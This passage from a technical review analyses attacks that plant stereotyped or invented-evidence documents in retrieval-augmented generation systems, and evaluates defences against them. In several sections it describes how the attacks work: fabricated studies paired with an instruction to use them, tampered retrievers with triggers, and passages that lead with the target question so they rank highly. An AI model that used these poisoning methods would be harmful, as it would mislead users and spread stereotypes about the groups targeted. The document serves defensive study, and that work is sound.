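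Scores also depend on the judge. For the same attacked answers, the average score was 8.96 from GPT-5.4 and 6.92 from Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A top score requires good supporting evidence as well as agreement with the claim, so an answer that repeats invented statistics can outscore one that states the same stereotype plainly. This scoring favours the full attack over a single planted sentence.

Refusals are a cruder measure, but they don't depend on these judges. On 447 items adapted from BBQ, the weaker version of the attack raised the share of responses that were not refusals from 59% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 44% to 88% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed a similar loss of "unknown" answers. But Yang and colleagues replaced BBQ's multiple-choice format with open questions, so the two experiments can't be compared on Diff-Bias.

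### Why age gave way first

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with large shifts on race and gender and almost none on age.

The difference may come from the tasks. The models Zhang and colleagues tested only had to pick an answer, and on age they already leaned heavily toward the stereotype. The models Yang and colleagues tested had to write in support of a stereotype, which developers train models not to do. That training is probably most thorough for race, gender and sexual orientation, which Yang and colleagues call safety-sensitive. If that is right, a planted claim about race might still influence a model's choice between two people, even if the model refuses to endorse the claim.

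Yang and colleagues asked some questions of that kind, such as which of two finalists should get a job. Under the full attack, the models supported the claims roughly as strongly as when asked about them directly. For the PoisonedRAG-style sentences, the published comparison appears to cover only direct questions, so it doesn't show how those sentences affect answers to indirect ones.

Some of the apparent resistance also came from the model that wrote the evidence. The weaker version of the attack used GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics. Yang and colleagues scored the evidence itself on the same scale, and the claims about race and gender started with weaker support:

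| Direct questions, whole dataset | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version: the evidence | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Weaker version: the answers | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Stronger version: the evidence | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Stronger version: the answers | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |

With better evidence, the gap between age and race in the answers shrank from 2.1 points to 1.1. Most of the remaining gap came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 6.9 on race and 9.4 on age. The PoisonedRAG-style sentences have no such scores, and a cautious writer could have softened them too.

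The weaker version's answers on race and gender also scored almost a point lower here than in the ten-claim comparison, so "7.5 or more" on race, gender and age slightly overstates that version's scores across the whole dataset.

The wording of the claims and questions also had a large effect. Yang and colleagues had used the chatbot Grok to write the dataset, so they rebuilt it with a model that had no safety training. The new claims included a reason for the stereotype, and the new questions often took the stereotype for granted. On the new dataset, GPT-4o scored 9.6 on race, 9.1 on gender and 9.7 on age under the weaker version of the attack. Without any attack, it scored 5.4 on race, up from 2.4 on the original dataset. A leading question can therefore remove much of whatever protection exists for race and gender, even without a planted document.

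### Reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus

Yang and colleagues ran the full attack on six more models, using 33 claims for each. Three of the models reason at length before they answer. The other three have input classifiers, which are separate models that can block a prompt before it reaches the generator.

| Model | Weaker version: average | Answers scoring 8 or more | Stronger version: average | Answers scoring 8 or more |
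|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.70 | 33 | 9.76 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.45 | 32 | 9.64 | 32 |
| o3-mini | 9.21 | 30 | 9.91 | 33 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 8.85 | 29 | 9.27 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.15 | 23 | 8.42 | 27 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 7.00 | 22 | 8.49 | 28 |

Reasoning gave no visible protection. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus did best, but their averages of about 7 combine strong endorsements with blocked prompts, which Yang and colleagues scored as 1. They inspected the failed attacks and found that nearly all were blocked prompts. Whenever the text passed the classifier, the model still endorsed it. If the classifier blocked nine of GPT-5.4's 33 prompts and the other 24 answers averaged 9.5, the overall average would be 7.18, almost exactly the published figure.

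The protection therefore came from the classifier, and the generator seems to have been about as easy to steer as the older models. When used as a judge, though, GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of GPT-4o's attacked answers as unsafe, compared with 11% of GPT-4o's normal answers. It can evidently recognize such answers when asked to look for them, so a separate model with a written policy can be used to screen answers.

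These tests are small, and 12 of the 33 claims concern brands, medicine, politics and psychological manipulation rather than stereotypes. Even if all 12 worked in the weaker version, at least 11 of the 21 stereotypes must also have scored 8 or more on GPT-5.4, and at least 10 on Claude 4.7 Opus. The true number for each model could be as high as 21. Yang and colleagues do not give these six models' scores without an attack, but it would be surprising if they were near 7.

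### What a document could do without the instruction

Retrieved passages don't normally contain an instruction to use the evidence. An attacker could hide one in a planted document, but a filter for commands might catch it. Adding it to the operator's prompt would require the same level of access as BRRA.

Yang and colleagues tested each part of the attack separately. Pairing the original claim with the instruction worked less well because the models often refused to endorse the claim. The attack was also weaker without the instruction, when the models tended to treat the text as evidence to quote. This plain-context version most resembles a poisoned document, but the paper reports its results only as a chart of score distributions. According to the main text, it used the rewritten evidence, but the chart's caption refers to the original claim. Another version did use the rewritten evidence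 without the full instruction and was also weaker, so the instruction fairly clearly strengthens the attack, though the size of the effect is unclear.

For race and gender, the PoisonedRAG-style results are the better guide to what an attacker could do with documents alone. A short planted sentence failed in those tests even with an instruction to use it, so it is unlikely to do better without one. The effect of a longer document full of invented studies is harder to predict. On race, it could score anywhere from about 2, the level without an attack, to the 7 or 8 of the full attack. An attacker who controls only documents has the best prospects on age.

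The attack could work better in a real RAG system for two reasons. Many RAG prompts, including the one in the BiasRAG experiments, already tell the model to answer from the retrieved documents, which is a milder form of the attack's instruction. The input classifiers may also have reacted partly to that instruction, in which case an ordinary-looking passage would pass more easily. Honest documents in the top-k would weaken the attack, and Yang and colleagues included none. Fact-checking could also expose invented studies, unlike the true but selective passages of Wu and Saxena.

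Researchers could answer most of these questions by planting the rewritten evidence in a document collection and running GPT-5.4 with an ordinary RAG prompt, both with and without competing genuine documents. The only new material they would need is a retriever.

### False authority or mere relevance

Yang and colleagues attribute their results to authority bias, a tendency to trust text that looks like credible research. Their comparison doesn't isolate this bias because the rewritten evidence, besides containing false signs of authority, is longer than a PoisonedRAG-style sentence and offers more reasons. Testing a text of the same length that made the same argument without studies or statistics would have shown how much the signs of authority added.

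An older experiment suggests that it might add little. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and asked for a one-word answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model sided with it:

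$$\text{WR}(p)=\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the answer, given }p\text{ and }p'\text{, agrees with }p\big]$$

Here $P'$ is the set of opposing passages. Each pair appeared in both orders because order can affect the answer. For a passage paired with five opposing passages, there are therefore ten answers, and if seven agree with the passage, its win rate is 70%.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it, but stating at the top which question the passage addressed raised the win rate substantially. Similarity to the question also strongly predicted which unedited passages won, for every model except GPT-4. The question that PoisonedRAG adds to a passage to improve its ranking may therefore also make the generator more likely to accept the passage's answer.

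The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wan and colleagues measured what makes a model follow one relevant passage over another on questions it is unlikely to refuse. Yang and colleagues had no opposing passage, but they had to overcome the model's tendency not to endorse stereotypes. Signs of research might help overcome a refusal even if they don't help a passage prevail over another source. Wan and colleagues also edited real web pages, many of which already contained evidence, so adding one more reference may have had little effect. The models they tested were from 2023.

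A cleaner test of authority supports Yang and colleagues, at least on factual questions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a short note to trivia questions endorsing a wrong answer. When the note credited a verified source, seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, abandoned 45% to 88% of their previously correct answers. In the five open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra also changed only how authoritative the note sounded, keeping the question and wrong answer fixed. A hedged suggestion always changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

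They then looked for this effect inside the models. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations with and without a source's endorsement, treated the difference as a direction $v$ of length 1, and removed that direction from each activation $h$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

When α is 1, the activation keeps nothing along the removed direction, so an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) give (0, 4). Removing the direction cut agreement with the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS, but barely changed it in Gemma 4. In three models, removing the direction for a user's endorsement instead lowered agreement with sources by at most 11 points. Training a model to stop flattering its users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept what documents claim.

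Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that the verified source didn't sway, yet it scored 9.45 under Yang and colleagues' attack. Something other than the appearance of authority must explain much of that score. The instruction is the obvious candidate, though the model may also have resisted the verified source because it could remember the answers to trivia questions, which isn't possible with a stereotype.

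Invented citations can backfire. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached invented references to true and false claims. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the references reduced errors on false claims by about 7 to 14 points and raised errors on true ones by 15 to 22. This pattern is consistent with the references making these models more suspicious of any claim. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference to any model, so an attacker probably gains little by choosing a famous one.

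A source can also lead to a stereotyped answer without being persuasive. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models with scenes that included a concept associated with women but unrelated to the person described. The models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral control. By contrast, *Lost in Translation* (2026) put a bare assertion that stereotypes are true before its test sentences, and the ten models' English bias scores rose by an average of only 0.013. A document's subject matter may therefore be enough to influence a guess about a person, while getting a model to defend a stereotype takes something closer to an argument.

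### Stereotype tests on models released since

GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus are no longer their developers' newest models. Anthropic ran BBQ on Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and ran its standard safety evaluations, which include bias tests, on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1 appears to be the newest model with a documented bias test. Its successor came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

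BBQ normally includes no retrieved documents, so even an excellent score is little evidence of how planted documents would affect a model's answers. Developers could test this with little extra work by rerunning the same BBQ questions with biased passages in the prompt. The choice of test would still matter, since *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that ten bias tests did not rank ten frontier models the same way.

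## Defences tried in 2025 and 2026

A defence can act at any point between the document collection and the final answer. Most defences tried against stereotyped documents come from the same papers as the attacks. The BiasRAG and BRRA papers seem to have tested at least some of their defences against a weaker attack than the one in their main results.

### Filtering documents and rewriting questions

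Bagwe and colleagues tried three common precautions against BiasRAG. Query rewriting rephrases the user's question before the search, which could remove the trigger. Data filtering removes suspicious documents. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

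Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores far higher, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text could catch Zhong and colleagues' passages. It should miss most of BiasRAG's planted documents, because the attacker searches for text with low perplexity.

The attack succeeded on 59.2% of questions with no defence, 60.8% with rewriting, 62.6% with data filtering and 57.2% with the perplexity filter. The reported margins run from 1.2 to 8.3 points, so none of the three defences had a clear effect.

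The undefended figure is far from the headline 90% and exactly matches the rate that Bagwe and colleagues report for the planted documents without the tampered encoder. If the defences were tested against only that half of the attack, the trigger did nothing and rewriting had nothing to remove. The results would then show that the planted documents get past these filters, but not whether rewriting stops the complete attack. Bagwe and colleagues also recommend recording where a retriever came from, scoring documents for trustworthiness and scanning answers for bias, but they tested none of these.

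A better filter could help even if it missed some documents. Zhang and colleagues lowered the stereotyped share of their collection in steps and filled the rest with anti-stereotyped sentences. These are the Diff-Bias scores on ambiguous gender questions:

| Stereotyped share | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 4.6 | 2.6 | −3.1 | −5.3 | −8.4 |

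When a quarter of the sentences were still stereotyped, Qwen-7B-Instruct scored close to the 10.0 it got without documents. But it answered "unknown" to only 58% to 63% of questions when given the stereotyped, mixed or anti-stereotyped sets, compared with 81% without documents. A real filter would leave behind ordinary text rather than anti-stereotypes. If the planted documents the filter missed ranked highest, their share of the collection would hardly matter.

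Filtering only the category that a question concerns isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues collected documents only on gender, race, religion and age, then asked about nationality, disability, physical appearance and sexual orientation. On nationality, GPT-3.5's Diff-Bias still rose from 17.8 to 24.1, and 68% of the sentences retrieved for those questions were about race. Qwen-7B-Instruct's score on physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5. Scores on sexual orientation barely changed.

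An operator can also add documents that counter stereotypes. *CatRAG* (2026), a method for reducing a model's own bias, includes a small collection of balanced statements, such as that a substantial fraction of nurses are men. These are milder than the reversed stereotypes in Zhang and colleagues' anti-stereotyped set, so they may lead the model to guess less. They would still have to outrank any documents an attacker planted.

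### Searching with altered copies of the question

The first stage of Wang and colleagues' defence against BRRA adds random noise to the question's embedding. The system searches with the original and with several noisy copies, $h_q+\delta\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is random and $\delta$ sets its strength. It then scores each document by the share $f(d)$ of the searches that returned it and by its average rank $\bar r(d)$:

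$$S(d)=\omega_1 f(d)+\frac{\omega_2}{\bar r(d)}$$

With four searches and both weights set to 0.5, a document that ranks first every time scores 1. One that appears in two searches, at an average rank of 4, scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

The method therefore favours documents that keep their place in the ranking when noise is added. This should make a planted document less effective if it only just reaches the top-k for one exact question. However, BRRA can pull its documents very close to the question, and such documents tend to keep their place too. For example, a planted document might have a similarity of 0.92 to the question and an honest one 0.80, with nothing else in common between them. With 768-dimensional embeddings, noise strong enough to swap them one time in six would be about four and a half times as long as the question's embedding. That much noise would also scramble the ranking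 of honest documents. The defence doesn't apply to BM25, which has no embeddings to alter.

The published results are hard to read because Wang and colleagues give each defended rate with a relative improvement but leave out the rate before the defence. That rate follows from the other two:

$$\text{undefended rate}=\frac{\text{defended rate}}{1-\text{improvement}}$$

With the altered searches, GPT-4o-mini had a bias selection rate of 63.6% on positive gender questions. The reported "improvement" of −11.4% implies a rate of 57% without the defence. That matches the rate for plain corpus poisoning, one of the weaker attacks that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, whereas BRRA's rate was 80%. On negative questions, the implied rate is 50%, which also matches plain poisoning rather than BRRA's 80%. The GPT-4o-mini results therefore seem to come from testing the defence against plain poisoning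 instead of BRRA.

For the other three generators, the implied rates are 82% to 100%, well above the 53% to 80% in the attack tests. At least part of the gap comes from a change in counting, because the defence results appear to leave out every "can't be determined" answer. The fairness score beside each rate appears to be 1 minus the difference between stereotyped and reversed answers as a share of 15 questions. If the results were calculated this way, all the figures fit whole numbers of answers. Each cell below gives stereotyped / reversed / remaining answers, and the remaining ones were presumably "can't be determined".

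| Generator and gender questions | No defence | Altered searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, positive | 4 / 3 / 8 | 7 / 4 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, positive | 6 / 0 / 9 | 5 / 1 / 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, negative | 9 / 0 / 6 | 5 / 3 / 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, negative | 11 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 6 |
| Llama-3-8B, positive | 12 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 6 / 4 |
| Llama-3-8B, negative | 9 / 2 / 4 | 5 / 4 / 6 |

(Two rows are missing because an even split doesn't reveal how many answers there were.)

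Llama's undefended counts are the same as its counts under BRRA, so the Llama test appears to have used that attack. Qwen's undefended counts match its BRRA counts on disability but not gender, and DeepSeek's match on neither.

On positive questions, the altered searches cut Llama's stereotyped answers by more than half. But the model still guessed on 11 of the 15 questions, compared with 13 before. Its guesses were now split about evenly between stereotyped and reversed answers, which are equally unfounded when the question is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues report a 609% increase in accuracy, but by these counts that is the increase in the reversed share of guesses, from 1 in 13 to 6 in 11.

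Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a related problem with factual questions, where some defences prevented attacks but also introduced answers containing the attacker's target. They recommend comparing the same questions in all four combinations of with and without the attack and with and without the defence. Those four runs would have supplied the baselines missing here.

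### Systems that check what they retrieve

Some RAG systems already judge their own sources. Self-RAG trains the generator to decide when it needs documents and to criticize its own output. Corrective RAG (CRAG) assesses the retrieved documents and looks for others if they seem wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested both with Qwen-7B-Instruct. They retrained Self-RAG on that model because the original, built on Llama 2, often refused to answer questions about social bias. These are the gender Diff-Bias scores on ambiguous questions:

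| System | No retrieval | Stereotyped set | Mixed set | Anti-stereotyped set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 10.02 | 24.01 | 15.43 | 10.17 |
| Self-RAG | 6.95 | 17.61 | 15.68 | 16.47 |
| CRAG | 10.02 | 30.01 | 18.21 | 12.06 |

Self-RAG had the smallest rise with stereotyped documents, but its score was nearly as high with documents that contradicted the stereotype. CRAG did worse than ordinary RAG with all three collections. A likely reason is that both systems check for relevance and factual support, and a generalization about who works as a secretary is highly relevant to a question about which of two people was the secretary.

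The test also put CRAG at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues turned off its web search to keep the comparison fair, so when CRAG rejected a sentence from the stereotyped set, the only replacements were other stereotyped sentences. With web search, CRAG might have found a neutral one.

Other methods at this stage, including BiasDef, stance balancing and FARO, target slant or group balance instead, but their authors did not test them on planted stereotypes. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) similarly adjusts rankings to bring a protected group's exposure close to parity. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that fair search results don't necessarily produce fair answers, and that slants on different topics can cancel out in an average. Its method corrects each topic separately, using the generated answers as feedback.

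### Looking for outliers

A detector trained on known attacks may miss a new one. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried to avoid this by learning only what clean documents look like:

1. A model summarizes up to ten different combinations of five clean documents.
2. For each summary, the detector records the model's uncertainty (a score called TokenSAR), the summary's embedding and the activations in the model's last layer.
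3. The model summarizes a suspect combination, and a standard outlier test compares its three measurements with the clean ones.

Levi tested the detector with Llama-3.1 8B, 100 HotpotQA questions and PoisonedRAG's planted texts. It missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned combinations, or 19.5%. It missed the same number when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary, so the defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting.

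TokenSAR flagged all 2,010 detected cases, so the other two measurements added nothing to the total, although Levi describes the three as complementary.

The larger gap is that Levi did not measure false alarms. This matters especially for the embeddings and activations, which the detector judges by their distance from the centre of ten clean examples. That centre is closer to those ten than to new examples of the same kind. If summaries scatter evenly in many dimensions, a new harmless one will be about 11% farther from the centre than those ten, and the test could flag it for that reason alone. Levi acknowledges that these distances depend on each other and plans a larger study.

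PoisonedRAG's texts may also be unusually easy to detect. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that they begin with a copy of the question, a shortcut that can inflate a detector's score. It reports every miss rate together with its false-alarm rate. Another defence, *ShieldRAG* (2026), includes a filter for documents with abnormal word overlap with the question. With five poisoned documents, 5% of attacks succeeded against the full system, and 12% succeeded when that filter was removed. Detection gets much harder when attackers adapt. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites attacks that raised detectors' miss rates to about 96%.

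Levi did not test stereotypes. The detector probably works in part because a false fact contradicts the genuine documents, which makes the model less certain. A generalization about grandfathers doesn't contradict anything in an ordinary article about phone apps, so the signal could be much weaker.

### Summaries, prompts and preference training

Zhang and colleagues also tried four ways of protecting the generator from documents it had already received:

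- **Neutral summaries.** GPT-3.5 condenses the retrieved sentences and leaves out subjective or stereotyped wording. The generator sees only the summary.
- **Worked examples.** The prompt starts with BBQ questions and their correct answers.
- **A two-stage prompt.** The generator first answers a version of the question with placeholders instead of social groups. It then answers the real question, guided by its first answer and an instruction to ignore stereotypes.
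- **Preference training.** The generator trains on 8,000 dialogues from GenderAlign, each with a less biased and a more biased reply.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

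Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under $\pi_0$.

The table gives gender Diff-Bias on ambiguous questions. All columns after the second use the stereotyped set.

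| Generator | No documents | No defence | Summaries | Examples | Two-stage prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 6.38 | 25.20 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 10.02 | 24.01 | 18.30 | 21.78 | 23.0 | 21.68 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.77 | 13.99 | 9.52 | 13.63 | 20.44 | – |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | −2.38 | 4.61 | −3.42 | 2.43 | 16.76 | 3.32 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | – | – | – | 10.06 |

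Summarizing was the only prompt-level method that lowered the score of all four generators. It removed nearly 90% of the rise in score for GPT-3.5 but only about 40% for Qwen-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B. Hu and colleagues had also found that summarizing reduced toxicity the most. However, the method acts on wording, so it would probably not filter out true but one-sided facts stated in neutral language.

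Results for the two-stage prompt show why a bias test without retrieval isn't enough. Without documents, the prompt cut Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 10.02 to 0.69. With stereotyped documents, the score was 23.0, almost the same as with no defence, and both Qwen-14B models became much worse. GPT-3.5's score went to exactly zero. Nobody has explained the difference. Some models may pick a person in the first stage, when the question has only placeholders, and then justify that choice.

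Preference training lowered all three scores, but only Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 4.6 points is larger than the rough 95% margin around the undefended score. The drops for the two Qwen models, 2.3 and 1.3 points, could be noise, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the training as a robust way to reduce bias is too strong. In Qwen-7B-Instruct, training lowered the score without documents by more than the score with them, so it did not reduce the documents' effect, which was 14.0 points before training and 15.4 after.

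### Telling the generator to be fair

Warning the model does little on its own. Zhang and colleagues' prompts already included a warning that the sentences might be biased, but the scores still rose. Yang and colleagues added a warning to the user's question, but this did not work against their invented evidence. Putting the warning in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, helped slightly but failed against well-disguised claims.

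The second stage of Wang and colleagues' defence adjusts its warning to the documents. For each social group $t$, it counts the stereotyped statements $s_t$ and anti-stereotyped statements $a_t$ in the retrieved text $D$, then averages over the groups $T$:

$$\text{Fairness}(D)=1-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\frac{s_t-a_t}{s_t+a_t}\right|$$

Four stereotyped statements and one anti-stereotyped statement about a group give a score of 1 − (4 − 1)/5 = 0.4. The system gives a strong instruction to be fair when the score is low and a mild one when it is high. It also compares the finished answer with known stereotypes and generates a new answer if the two are too similar.

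The formula treats two stereotypes and two anti-stereotypes as perfectly fair, even though Zhang and colleagues found that such a mixture still makes models guess. It also depends on recognizing stereotypes.

Even so, the results are better than the published accuracy figures suggest. On positive questions, Llama-3-8B's stereotyped answers fell from 12 out of 15 to 4, while answers that were presumably "can't be determined" rose from 2 to 9. On negative questions, Qwen-2.5-32B's stereotyped answers fell from 11 to 2, while the presumed "can't be determined" answers rose from 3 to 12. Altering the searches alone had mostly evened out the guesses, so the instructions probably caused much of the return to "can't be determined".

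Wang and colleagues highlight a 900% increase in Qwen's accuracy on positive questions, from 1 reversed answer in 10 guesses before the defence to 4 in 4 after it. The more useful result is that, with the defence, Qwen did not guess on 11 of the 15 questions. The paper reports no accuracy gain for DeepSeek-R1, apparently because its accuracy started at zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

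It is unclear how much of this improvement would remain under further testing. Wang and colleagues did not test the instructions without the altered searches. BRRA also uses a prompt that presents the documents as fact. If the defence replaced that prompt, some of the improvement came from removing part of the attack. Wang and colleagues also did not give separate results for questions whose context contains the answer, so the defended models may simply have become too cautious.

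### Answering from each document separately

If planted documents are a minority of the top-k, the generator can read them separately from the genuine ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group and then combines the answers. The system can extract keywords from every answer, keep the frequent ones and prompt the model for a final answer based on those. Alternatively, it can combine the model's next-token predictions across the groups at each step.

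If the model answers separately from each of ten passages, two planted passages can corrupt at most two answers. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, the attacker's wording is dropped unless an answer from a clean passage also contains it. This limit holds however persuasive the planted passages are, so the defence can be certified. The defence offers no protection when most of the retrieved passages are planted, as in the main PoisonedRAG tests.

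The method was designed for corrupted facts, and nobody appears to have tested it on planted stereotypes. Wang and colleagues doubt that defences of this type can stop bias in credible-looking text, but they didn't test this one. The method could work well on an ambiguous BBQ question if most groups answered "unknown". It could also make a model's own bias worse. If each of nine groups independently had a 60% chance of naming the grandfather, a majority vote would name him 73% of the time.

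### Checking the finished answer

The last chance to stop a stereotyped answer is after the generator has written it. Yang and colleagues first tried Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, and GPT-4o with a detection prompt. Both were usually right when they flagged an answer, but neither caught more than 55% of the problematic answers.

They then wrote a policy describing the attack and gave it to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that reasons about a text under a written policy:

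| Dataset | Attacked answers flagged | Normal answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' own | 80.5% | 1.4% |
| Adapted BBQ | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements about minorities) | 72.3% | 3.5% |

The policy was the same for all three. Each check took about 0.45 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. The BBQ row is the best guide to how well the defence handles stereotypes, because more than half of Yang and colleagues' own dataset is other falsehoods, such as medical misinformation.

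Attacked answers would be rare in most systems, so even a false-alarm rate of 2.1% could make most warnings wrong. If 100 of every 100,000 answers were attacked, the model would detect 77 of them and flag about 2,100 normal ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct. That proportion might be higher in practice, because the normal answers in this test were all responses to sensitive questions, and everyday answers should cause fewer false alarms.

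Some of the missed answers may have been harmless, since 20 people who judged a sample of 30 attacked answers labelled 77% of them unsafe. But the answers in this test often repeated invented studies and statistics, which a checker can look for. An answer that only names "the grandfather" contains no such clue, and the checker would need to see the question to know that there wasn't enough information to answer it. Yang and colleagues also wrote the policy for their own attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

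### The defences compared

The results below use different attacks, models and measures, so they don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Tested against | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting, data filtering, perplexity filter | BiasRAG, perhaps without its tampered encoder | 57% to 63% success, against 59% undefended | Nearly everything |
| Altered searches | BRRA on Llama-3-8B; apparently plain poisoning on GPT-4o-mini | Stereotyped answers out of 15, positive questions: 12 → 5 for Llama, 4 → 7 for GPT-4o-mini | Both models guessed on 11 of 15 questions |
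| Self-RAG | Stereotyped set | Diff-Bias of 17.6, against 24.0 for ordinary RAG | 10.7 points above its score without documents |
| CRAG, without web search | Stereotyped set | Diff-Bias of 30.0, against 24.0 for ordinary RAG | Worse than no defence |
| Outlier detection | PoisonedRAG's false facts | Missed 19.5% | False alarms unknown; no stereotype test |
| Neutral summaries | Stereotyped set | Diff-Bias fell by 4.5 to 8.2 points in four models | Qwen-7B-Instruct still at 18.3 |
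| Two-stage prompt | Stereotyped set | 14.5 → 0 for GPT-3.5 | No real help for Qwen-7B-Instruct; worse for two other models |
| Preference training | Stereotyped set | Diff-Bias fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points in three models | Qwen-7B-Instruct still at 21.7 |
| Altered searches plus fairness instructions | BRRA on Llama-3-8B | Stereotyped answers, positive questions: 12 → 4 of 15 | Instructions not tested alone; possible excess caution |
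| Separate answers for each group of passages | Corrupted facts | Limits how many answers a few planted passages can affect | Fails if they fill the top-k; no stereotype test |
| Safeguard model with a written policy | Invented evidence, adapted BBQ | Caught 76.8%, with 2.1% false alarms | About a quarter missed; short answers and adaptive attackers untested |
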